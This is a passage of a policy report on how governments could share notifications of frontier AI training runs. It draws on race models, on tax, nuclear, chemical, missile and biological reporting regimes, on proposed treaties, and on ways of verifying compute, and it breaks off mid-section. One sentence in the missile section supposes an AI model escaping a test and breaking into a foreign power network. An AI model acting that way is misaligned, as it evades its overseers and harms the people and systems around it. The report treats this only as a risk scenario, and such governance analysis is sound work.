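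These cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off matters, but they don't show how often it is the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two rivals must first be open to a deal in principle. If they aren't, a better way of checking compliance won't help.

### The same trade-off for a training report

Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, so applying their argument to training runs extends it. Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed that no developer would use more than 10^27 FLOP in a single run. The invented run, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would comply. How much would the American government have to report about the run to convince the Chinese government of this?

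If Washington told Beijing only a training run's total compute and dates, it would expose little, but the information wouldn't help Beijing find a second, unreported run. If Washington added the location, chips and power supply of every large cluster, Chinese analysts could compare the list with satellite images, but could also use it to choose targets for sabotage. Inspectors who read the training logs could confirm the total, but might see the developer's algorithms in the same files. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with what the inspectors came to check.

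A Chinese report would raise the same problem with different secrets, such as where the chips came from. Coe and Vaynman's condition also suggests that if either government thought a secret training run could give it a decisive advantage, the other would demand very thorough monitoring, which is when the trade-off is hardest to avoid.

Satellites can see a large data centre, but it is harder to tell what it computes, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine this problem for technology in general, where states want to limit military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor as one solution, but a rival's spies may penetrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Techniques that confirm a total without exposing the underlying logs might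 also help.

The trade-off is much milder if the report doesn't have to prove anything. A government that wants time to prepare for a rival's large run can use the dates and an approximate size, even if it can't rule out other runs. It would need logs and inspectors if it also wanted the notice to prove that the rival was respecting a limit.

### How bad a disaster has to be

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, removes this limit. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and in a catastrophe each state loses C, which can be more than 1.

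Suppose the states are equally capable and losing is worth nothing. The formulas also need a value for uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology, which works like the inverse of decisiveness. With an uncertainty of 0.1 (a decisiveness of 10), they give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other does, but races if the other races.
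- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A report could be most useful in the middle range, because each state wants to know that the other has paused. In the lowest range, evidence that a rival had paused wouldn't persuade either state to stop. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races. A report that the leader had paused would then change nothing, because the laggard already expects it.

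If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a pause becomes easier. A report that made success look more certain could therefore encourage racing. Roussel and colleagues also suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead makes a pause easier, but they haven't modelled this. Their model also doesn't cover repeated decisions, more than two states or a race that continues after someone wins. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

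The result depends heavily on the value the modeller assigns to each outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and concludes that both sides cut safety to the minimum. With those payoffs, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so a report about the rival can't change a state's decision. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) instead assign each side 3 points if neither races and the same 3 points to a side that races alone, so neither side gains by starting a race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see mutual restraint as the rational choice, provided each side trusts the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions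 for cooperation. None of these payoffs is based on observations of what American or Chinese leaders would accept.

### Information other than capability

Information also means different things in different models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs pass through a period of very rapid progress in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the labs here share the discoveries themselves, whereas Armstrong's teams learn only how strong their rivals are. A training notification with a date and a total doesn't equalise the labs, so it can't have this effect.

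Sharing knowledge can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, another GovAI paper, a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology in exchange for other technical discoveries from the leader. Reporting on training might also reveal a state's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state whose rival doesn't know whether that state would abuse a decisive advantage. Advance notice of training might reassure the rival a little, though a state with bad intentions could send the same notice.

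In most of these models, the modeller decides who knows what, but real governments choose what to disclose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an informed AI system can publicly prove whether a defender is strong or weak. The system would reveal strength to deter an attack, so its silence suggests weakness. Silence could also suggest weakness if training reports were voluntary and governments announced only their most impressive runs. A rule that fixed the reports' contents in advance would make silence less revealing. The AI race may also affect what governments disclose, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that it will increase secrecy and make cooperation on safety research harder.

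Timing has received less attention, although the main purpose of a notification is to change when a rival learns something. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh of how the speed of monitoring affects a race between two firms. A notification sent before training would shorten the delay, and might even let outsiders learn of the capabilities before the company has them.

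Warnings and safety methods are harder to fit into the models, but they could matter more than knowledge of capability. If a report described a narrowly avoided loss of control, a government might raise its estimate of C. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause would become stable if both governments raised their estimates from 1.2 to 2.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give a rough estimate of how sharing a safety method might affect the risk. Suppose that, in the case with e = 1 and μ = 2, each report came with a method that halved the speed a team loses by being safe. This would have the same effect as doubling μ to 4. With public information, the chance of disaster would then be 23 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the teams kept both their capabilities and the method secret. A report that disclosed both capability and a safety method could therefore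 reduce the danger even where disclosing capability alone would increase it.

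## How other fields share sensitive reports between governments

Formal models describe what governments have reason to do with a report, but the best evidence of what they actually do comes from fields where they already exchange sensitive information. Tax authorities send each other reports on multinational companies, and international agencies collect declarations about nuclear material and dangerous chemicals. Rival governments warn each other of missile tests, and many governments describe their biological laboratories to each other every year.

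### Tax reports on multinational companies

A multinational company can cut its taxes by recording profits in countries with low rates, and a tax authority that sees only the local subsidiary's accounts may not notice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20 introduced country-by-country reporting about ten years ago to help tax authorities detect this. A group with annual revenue of at least €750 million must tell its home tax authority how much revenue, profit and tax it records in each country, how many people it employs there, and what tangible assets it has there.

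An American company with revenue of $2 billion and subsidiaries in Britain, Kenya and China would file one report with the US tax authority, the IRS, along with its annual tax return. According to the news service RegFollower, the IRS automatically sends the report to another country's government if the company has an entity there and the two governments have an arrangement for this. The US government signs such an arrangement only if a tax treaty or information agreement allows automatic exchange and the US finds that the other country keeps the information confidential and uses it properly.

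The British tax authority receives the report because Britain has had an arrangement with the United States since August 2017. China and Kenya do not receive it from the United States, although the company does business in both, because they are not on the IRS's list of partners. Mauritius and South Africa are the only African countries on the list.

The British authority may use the report to decide which companies to examine more closely, but not as a substitute for a proper audit. It would also face limits on passing the report on. The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, one of the treaties governments use for these exchanges, requires a recipient to get the sender's permission before passing information to a third country.

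More than 120 countries and territories legally require companies to file country-by-country reports, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025), and more than 4,900 bilateral exchange relationships are in place. Of these countries and territories, 101 had exchange agreements, up from 93 a year earlier, according to IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025). If the OECD counts each direction separately, as its *Automatic Exchange of Information* table does, 101 participants could have 10,100 relationships, so about half of the possible exchanges would be in place.

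Most governments use a multilateral agreement, which 115 countries and territories had signed by May 2026, according to RegFollower (2026). Two signatories exchange reports only after they activate the agreement with each other. China signed in 2016, but the United States has not signed and instead negotiates with one country at a time. It had 53 arrangements in operation in July 2026, according to Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Reviews CbC Report Exchange Status with No Changes* (2026). The world's two largest economies therefore don't automatically exchange these reports with each other.

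France still has no permanent arrangement with the United States for exchanging reports. Instead, the two governments have issued a series of joint statements that cover every financial year from 2016 to 2025. This suggests that governments that trust each other can exchange reports for a decade under temporary arrangements.

The exchange can be one-way. Orbitax's *Austria Updates list of countries and jurisdictions* (2026) lists 103 partners for Austria, some of which, including the Bahamas and Bahrain, send reports to Austria but receive none. A country that can't obtain a report from a company's home government can sometimes require the company's local subsidiary to file it. This gives home governments a reason to exchange reports, since their companies would otherwise face separate demands abroad. India agreed not to require local filing from American companies after reaching an arrangement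 with the IRS in 2019.

Security remains a weakness when governments share tax reports. In 2019 hackers stole the records of about five million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The breach mainly concerned individuals, but tax agencies also receive foreign reports on companies. The OECD's annual peer review covers confidentiality and appropriate use, so these agencies get more outside scrutiny than most recipients of secret information.

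A training notification could be shared the same way. The developer of the invented run would report once, to Washington, and a standing rule would send the report to London without a new decision each time. The sorting frameworks did not settle whether Kenya should receive the notification, but the tax system has a rule for such cases. A country with a stake in the company's activities is eligible, but it receives nothing until it has an agreement and passes the security review.

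The timetable would have to be much shorter, though. Under the OECD's rules, the home tax authority has up to 15 months after the end of the company's financial year to send a report. If the invented training run had begun in January 2025, the British government might not have heard about it until March 2027, almost two years after the model's release.

### Nuclear and chemical declarations

In nuclear and chemical arms control, states report to an international agency that keeps most of the details to itself.

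When a Japanese fuel plant receives a shipment of enriched uranium, it tells the Japanese nuclear authorities. They report the shipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), normally within 30 days of the end of the month it arrived. The agency compares their report with the sender's, and its inspectors can measure the material at the plant and check seals and cameras.

The IAEA doesn't forward the report to South Korea or China. Its standard agreement with states bars it from giving other governments what it learns, apart from limited information for its governing board and summaries that the states concerned agree to publish. Other governments receive the agency's conclusions instead. Each year it tells its members whether it has found signs that a state has diverted declared material and, for many states, whether it has found signs of undeclared material. A Korean official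 therefore has to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing a Japanese company's stock records.

More than 180 states have agreements of this kind. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, among them the United States and China, have much lighter duties and choose which civilian facilities to open. Several proposed AI bodies take the IAEA as their model. If they copied this feature, they would know least about the United States and China, which train most of the frontier models.

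The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme until 1991, partly in buildings at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors were checking declared material and had little authority to look for anything else. In 1997 the agency's members responded with a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency also failed in North Korea, although its checks worked. In 1992 its samples contradicted the country's declaration about its plutonium, but North Korea refused a special inspection, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

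Secrecy has been imperfect as well. The agency's restricted reports on Iran have often reached journalists on the day that board members received them.

The chemical system has the closest existing equivalent to a training notification. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks, but it can also be turned into mustard gas. If a company plans to make more than a tonne of it next year, its government must declare the plan to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at least 60 days before the year begins. If the company decides later, its government must give notice at least five days before production starts. The EU's rule for training runs also applies a quantity threshold to a private company's plans, but the developer must give notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, rather than a set time before training starts.

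The OPCW is between the tax system and the IAEA in how much it passes on. Other members can obtain some of the declared data, such as plant locations, under confidentiality rules, but they don't receive everything that inspectors learn about a company's production methods.

The OPCW has 193 members, nearly every country in the world, but their declarations can still be false. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, records that 42 munitions left over from the Assad government's programme were destroyed that August. The OPCW's members had suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and restored them after Assad fell.

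The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but the British government accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in 2018 and 2020. Inspectors could verify what Russia had declared, but that didn't tell them whether the declaration was complete. Anyone trying to confirm that a developer had reported all of its large training runs would face the same difficulty.

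### Missile launches

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance. Today, if the Russian navy plans a test from a submarine, Russia sends the United States a message through a dedicated link between the two governments. The message gives the planned date, the general launch area and the area where the warhead should land. It stays valid for four days, so Russia doesn't need to send another if the launch is briefly delayed. The message doesn't have to reveal the missile's design or what the navy hopes to learn from the test.

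American satellites would detect the launch anyway, but the notice arrives first and makes it less likely that an officer will mistake a test for an attack. The satellites also discourage breaches, since they would reveal within minutes if a missile flew without notice or towards the wrong area.

The two governments still carry out the agreement, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), even though much else in their relations has collapsed. Russia and China have a similar arrangement, as do India and Pakistan. So bitter rivals can keep an exchange going for decades if both sides want it and each notice contains little information.

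A government can receive a notice and still fail to pass it on to the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a research rocket in January 1995, but the warning didn't reach the Russian radar operators. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

The 145 countries that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, which dates from 2002, promise to announce missile and space launches in advance and to describe their missile policies once a year. They upload both to a website that Austria manages and only subscribers can use. The code has no inspectors, is not legally binding, and leaves states free to launch. At a meeting of subscribers in May 2026, UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, pointed out that no treaty limits the spread or use of missiles.

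The Hague Code of Conduct sets no clear deadline for notices and doesn't firmly define which missiles they should cover, according to Nonproliferation.eu. It also doesn't cover cruise missiles or drones, as experts discussed at a meeting described in VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026). Subscribers' interest is sometimes limited too. Only roughly half of them attended the annual meeting in 2014 (67 delegations) and 2015 (63), according to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCoC)*.

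China has never subscribed. In July 2026 it fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, and Taiwanese sources said it landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had warned them. The US State Department complained that China had notified it only a few hours ahead and with too little detail.

The following month the United States and 40 other governments asked all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. They asked for only four facts: the general class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the direction (reproduced in Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and said that China's past notices had been voluntary. China's agreement with Russia suggests that China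 doesn't object to notifications in principle. It may be less willing to join a scheme that its rivals promote, or to let voluntary notices become an obligation.

A comparable notice for the invented run could fit in one sentence: an American company will start a training run above 10^26 FLOP between 1 and 4 March, and it should last about 100 days. This would give a rival almost nothing to copy. But it would be less useful than a missile notice, because nobody is likely to mistake a training run for an attack.

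The missile agreement may be a better template for reporting some AI incidents. If an American AI model broke out of a test and into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might well suspect the US government. A quick message from US officials could make a dangerous response less likely, and the Chinese government would already have some evidence to check it against.

### Biological declarations

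The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no agency to check compliance. Since 1987 its members have instead sent each other annual reports, called confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and past weapons work.

An official, often in the foreign ministry, collects the information from laboratories and other ministries and fills in six forms by 15 April. The official sends them to the convention's support unit in Geneva, which has a staff of four. The official can publish the report or restrict it to members. About 65 per cent of the reports in 2025 were restricted. Any member may read the restricted reports, even if it has never submitted a report of its own.

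Participation has improved slowly. It took 34 years, until 2021, for more than half of the members to report in a single year, according to *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*. A record 113 members, about 60 per cent, reported in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had sent that year's report, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

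In August 2025, the head of the unit told delegates that only 67 members had met that year's deadline. The number that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, after the unit trained officials from 145 countries. Many officials had told the unit that they had no legal authority to demand the information from laboratories (United Nations, 2025). American officials would have the same problem if they promised China regular training notifications, since no federal law requires developers to supply them.

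Few people seem to read the reports, and no one at the convention has the job of summarising them. The unit surveyed about 60 officials at a workshop in 2024, and 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never looked at other countries' submissions. Seven per cent, or about four people, said they did so regularly. More than three quarters thought it would be worth discussing the reports together. The sample was small and not representative, but these were the officials responsible for their own countries' reports.

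No one checks whether the reports are true. The Soviet Union took part from 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which its reports didn't mention. The head of the unit reminded delegates that the reports don't replace verification and that their designers never intended them to test compliance.

Members tried to add checks, but talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The American negotiator argued that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks faced the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspections thorough enough to be useful would have exposed too much.

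A working group began a new round of talks in 2023. It works by consensus, so one country can block the result. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for a network of non-governmental organisations, writes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegates in February couldn't agree even on whether to list past proposals for improving the reports. By August they had settled about 90 per cent of the text. The remaining disputes included one over a Russian proposal that governments also report on their military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

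### How the designs differ

| System | Structure | Reciprocity | Passing information on | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax reports | Many pairs with common rules | Usually two-way; some partners only send | Only with the sender's permission, under the main treaty | Company audits; peer review of governments | Fines for companies; partners can suspend exchange |
| Nuclear declarations | One agency | Lighter duties for five nuclear powers | The agency shares conclusions, few details | Inspections and monitoring | Referral to the UN Security Council |
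| Chemical declarations | One agency | Same basic duties for all members | Members get some data in confidence | Inspections | Loss of rights; referral to the UN |
| US-Russian launch notices | One pair | Equal duties | Little in them needs protection | Satellites and radar | None beyond political cost |
| Hague Code | Shared website | Subscribers promise the same notices | Subscribers only | No inspectors; others can observe launches | None |
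| Biological reports | Small unit and shared website | Non-reporting members can still read | Each sender chooses public or members only | None | None |

Whether governments share reports through a central agency or in pairs matters most for which countries get left out. Ten countries need 45 agreements to connect every pair, but only ten to connect each country to an agency. But separate agreements make it easier for a government to exclude certain countries, as the United States does with its tax reports. The multilateral tax agreement combines the two approaches by giving every government the same text and letting each choose its partners. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a confidentiality arrangement before the Commission shares a notification, could lead to something similar.

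Strict reciprocity doesn't seem essential. The tax system works even though some governments send reports without receiving any, probably because a company's home government has to collect the report anyway. The biological system, where members can read reports without submitting their own, has had more trouble. But its reports are also voluntary, and many governments lack the staff to write them, so free-riding is unlikely to be the main cause.

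A legal duty on companies probably explains more of the difference. The tax authority that sends a report abroad can fine a company for not filing it. No government has that power over another state, and even a well-staffed agency with inspectors couldn't make North Korea comply. An exchange of training notifications would therefore be more dependable if each government first required companies to report under its own law, as the EU does. It would still depend on each government's willingness to enforce that law and pass on the reports.

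### Where training runs are different

Pistillo and Stix argue that AI institutes could exchange sensitive findings safely because governments already share such information every day in other fields. For example, the American and British nuclear safety regulators exchange technical information about plants, and health agencies in Britain and the EU exchange information about infectious diseases. These examples show that officials know how to write and follow confidentiality rules. But the examples mostly involve friendly governments, and AI differs from the older fields in ways that make some of the rules less useful.

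Governments already share tax reports and chemical declarations that come largely from private companies, but information about frontier AI developers is harder to anonymize because there are so few of them. One EU law that Pistillo and Stix cite lets officials at the European financial markets authority disclose confidential information in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify a particular firm. This works when there are hundreds of firms, but a summary of three planned training runs would hardly disguise who had planned them. Governments also have decades of experience auditing companies and weighing uranium, whereas AI developers usually understand their own technology much better than the officials who would receive their reports.

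The older systems also change slowly. Governments last made major changes to the biological forms in 1991. The chemical convention's members added Novichok agents to its lists only in 2019, the first such change in its history and more than a year after the attack in Britain. The biological convention holds a full review about every five years. If governments revised a 10^26 FLOP threshold only every five years, a developer could reach the same capability with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the next review, even on the lowest estimate of efficiency gains. A reporting system for AI would need a technical body with the power to change thresholds and forms between meetings of ministers.

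Training is also harder to observe than a missile launch or a stock of uranium. Nuclear accounting works because uranium is a physical substance, so whatever enters a plant must remain there, leave or end up as waste. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original intact, and the chips that train a model can also run models for customers. Biology, the field where governments have never managed to agree on inspections, has a similar problem because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

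Frontier training runs need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are harder to hide than a biological laboratory. They would become easier to hide if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, or to spread a run across many small sites. Governments would then have to rely more on what developers chose to declare, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention now rely on each other's declarations.

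## Proposed international arrangements and how reports would be checked

Researchers have proposed several arrangements for sharing reports about training runs across borders under common rules. The simplest would add an international layer to national reporting, while the most ambitious would ban nearly all frontier training. The proposals differ in what other states would see and how they would secure compliance. Each also needs a way to verify reports, and the available methods are much better at confirming declared training runs than at ruling out hidden ones.

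### Reports from developers and cloud companies

The regime that Trager presented in Seoul would collect reports from both developers and compute providers, so that officials could compare the two. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which Trager co-wrote, argues that providers should have legal obligations related to AI development. Without such obligations, a provider could decline to report on its customers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Trager thought providers could build on the methods they already use to detect crimes such as unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

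The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a stricter version. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the chip provider would verify the notification before supplying the chips. If the invented developer wanted to rent 28,000 chips in Norway, the Norwegian data centre would refuse the job without proof of notification. Governments could later add a licence, so that only certified developers from participating countries could rent this much computing power.

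This works well for developers that rent data centres. But some of the largest developers, such as Google, own theirs. They would be checking their own reports, so someone else has to check them.

### An agency backed by access to chips

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would set common standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of frontier AI. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to take part by barring its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country whose national rules the agency had not certified. A country that lost its certification could regain access to the chips by correcting its rules.

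Belfield contrasts his proposed agency with a 2023 proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify jurisdictions, as international bodies do in aviation and shipping. For the hypothetical training run, Trager's organisation would check whether American law required developers to report and whether officials enforced it. Belfield's agency could also examine the developer and its data centre. He regards the difference as one of degree.

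The agency would develop gradually from the International Network. National institutes would first share dates and test results, then agree on standards at AI summits, and only later accept monitoring and audits. The nuclear agency took 13 years to agree on a model for inspections, so Belfield treats inspections as a distant goal.

China would probably stay outside Belfield's proposed agency. He sees advantages in having every frontier state in one forum, but he expects that general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage will prevent it. The agency would therefore mostly circulate reports among American allies. He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together. Partner governments would then learn about a run by taking part in it, but China would still learn about it only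 if the project shared the information.

### A treaty to halt dangerous development

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Reporting serves a much larger aim in the draft, which is to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

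The proposed treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The invented run is 120 times that size, so it would be prohibited even if it were reported. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would not need to be reported.

Suppose a Kenyan university wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take 16 H100 chips about five weeks. The Kenyan government would have to give the treaty's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body would also pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments.

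*Article IV*, an undated online version of the treaty's rules on training, would instead have a new agency receive the declarations and keep them from other parties unless it found a violation. The agency would then give every party enough information to judge whether a violation had occurred. It could ask for more time, but if it did not respond within 30 days, the training run could go ahead.

Under that rule, the Kenyan university could report its code without handing it to a foreign government. But the United States and China would each have to rely on the agency's word that the other was complying. Scher and colleagues believe that both would insist on doing their own analysis. They are probably right, but under their solution the two leading AI powers would receive the code of every mid-sized developer in the world, while other members would have no matching right to see American or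 Chinese declarations.

### Notices between Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues also sketch stages that could lead to their treaty, and the second stage looks much more like ordinary reporting. The American and Chinese governments would notify each other before major training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Once a year they would exchange confidential descriptions of their most consequential systems. These would cover the systems' purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Other countries could later make similar disclosures in a standard format.

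This proposal is a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. Still, neither government would have to accept a halt before trying it, and the notice could be as short as a missile-launch notice. The list of data centres would be harder to agree on, since it could help an attacker choose targets.

| Design | Who reports | To whom | What other states see | Who may join | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
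| Regime presented in Seoul | Developers and compute providers | An international reporting system | Undecided; providers would report only metadata where possible | No stated limit | No stated penalty |
| Notification checked by providers | Developers | Host government or an international body | Where large runs take place and who conducts them | Participating jurisdictions | The provider refuses to supply chips |
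| Agency with chip access | Developers, under national rules | National institutes, with monitoring by the agency | Institutes share dates and test results | Mainly US allies | The country loses access to advanced chips |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Governments, for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A technical body | The US and China see everything; others see little | All states, led by the US and China | Sanctions or loss of chips; sabotage or military force as a last resort |
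| Online version of its training rules | As above | A new agency | Nothing, unless the agency finds a violation | Parties to the treaty | The agency informs all parties |
| US–Chinese notices | The two governments | Each other | Nothing at first | The two governments; others later | No stated penalty |

### Comparing a report with chips and electricity

Suppose the invented developer reports using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. An outsider can check this claim against physical facts that the developer could not easily change.

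A **chip register** shows how much computing power the developer could have used. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarises a report that recommends an international register alongside reports on training compute. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have an international non-profit keep one. If the register listed only 10,000 H100 chips for the developer, the developer's claim would be false, because at half their peak speed those chips could do only about 4.3 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. With 100,000 chips, the claim would be possible, but the developer would have to explain what most of them were doing.

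Belfield thinks a register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This would cover most of the advanced chips used in the West. But it would miss chips designed by Huawei and made in China, so American officials would learn little about a Chinese training run that used them.

Auditors could check a random sample of chips instead of inspecting every one. If a developer registered 28,000 chips at one site but secretly moved 5 per cent of them elsewhere, auditors who looked for 60 randomly chosen registered chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing.

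**Electricity use** gives a second estimate. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 28,000 chips use about 94 million kilowatt-hours in 100 days. The checker then has to guess how efficiently the chips worked. If each chip did 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is between 0.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The meter reading is therefore consistent with the developer's figure if the chips worked efficiently, but the checker can't tell from it whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP.

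**Data-centre records** are more precise, since they show which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator could use them to show that no large training run took place, a method it calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, proves that enough of the entries are correct, and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

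A data centre with 40,000 H100 chips has 96 million chip-hours available over 100 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 56 million at 5 × 10^14. If the operator can prove that its chips spent 50 million chip-hours answering customers' questions, the remaining 46 million are too few for the run. Two such centres would together have 92 million left, which is enough, so the argument works only if the checker knows about every large centre.

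The operator also has to prove that its entries are true. For example, the checker can repeat a random sample of the recorded jobs and see whether the results match. But the jobs may contain trade secrets or customers' data, so the checker has to repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and compare the building with its paperwork. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access, and that access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

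Belfield proposes limiting visits to the largest data centres. Inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment, without looking at what the chips were computing. This would address some of the worries about trade secrets that helped defeat inspections for biological weapons.

Scher and colleagues also propose inspections of undeclared sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the team. But each inspection would also need the unanimous agreement of the treaty's Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The proposal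 relies on each country's intelligence services for a second source of evidence, although satellite images can't replace on-site inspections.

Intelligence services also find large sites much more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The hypothetical training run would be fairly easy to find if its 28,000 chips were at one site, but much harder if they were spread across 28 sites with 1,000 each.

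Employees can reveal things that cameras and meters would miss, such as a second set of records. The draft treaty would void any contract that stopped them from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, partly because governments have long experience with them. But governments would have to protect people whom their own security services may regard as spies. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, and acknowledged that states might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

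### Fixing the record with cryptography

A cryptographic commitment prevents a dishonest developer from waiting to see what inspectors find and then changing its records to match. The developer makes the commitment before the inspection, without showing its records to anyone, and can later prove that it hasn't altered them.

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

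Suppose the invented developer adds a long random number to its training log each evening, computes the fingerprint of the result and sends the fingerprint to the Kenyan government. Kenyan officials can't learn anything about the training from the fingerprint. The random number prevents them from finding a match by guessing likely entries and computing their fingerprints. If a dispute arises a year later about day 40, the developer can show them that day's log and random number. They compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the one they received at the time.

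A matching fingerprint proves only that the log has not changed since day 40. If the developer used 28,000 chips that day but recorded 10,000, the fingerprint would still be valid and the log would still be false. Commitments are useful because the developer has to give its account before it knows what others will learn from the chip register, the electricity meter or an employee. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, because more sophisticated methods will take years.

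### A yes-or-no answer

Checks like these could also let a government verify one fact about a run without learning the rest. Imagine that Washington and Beijing agree to tell each other only whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. For the invented run, they could proceed as follows:

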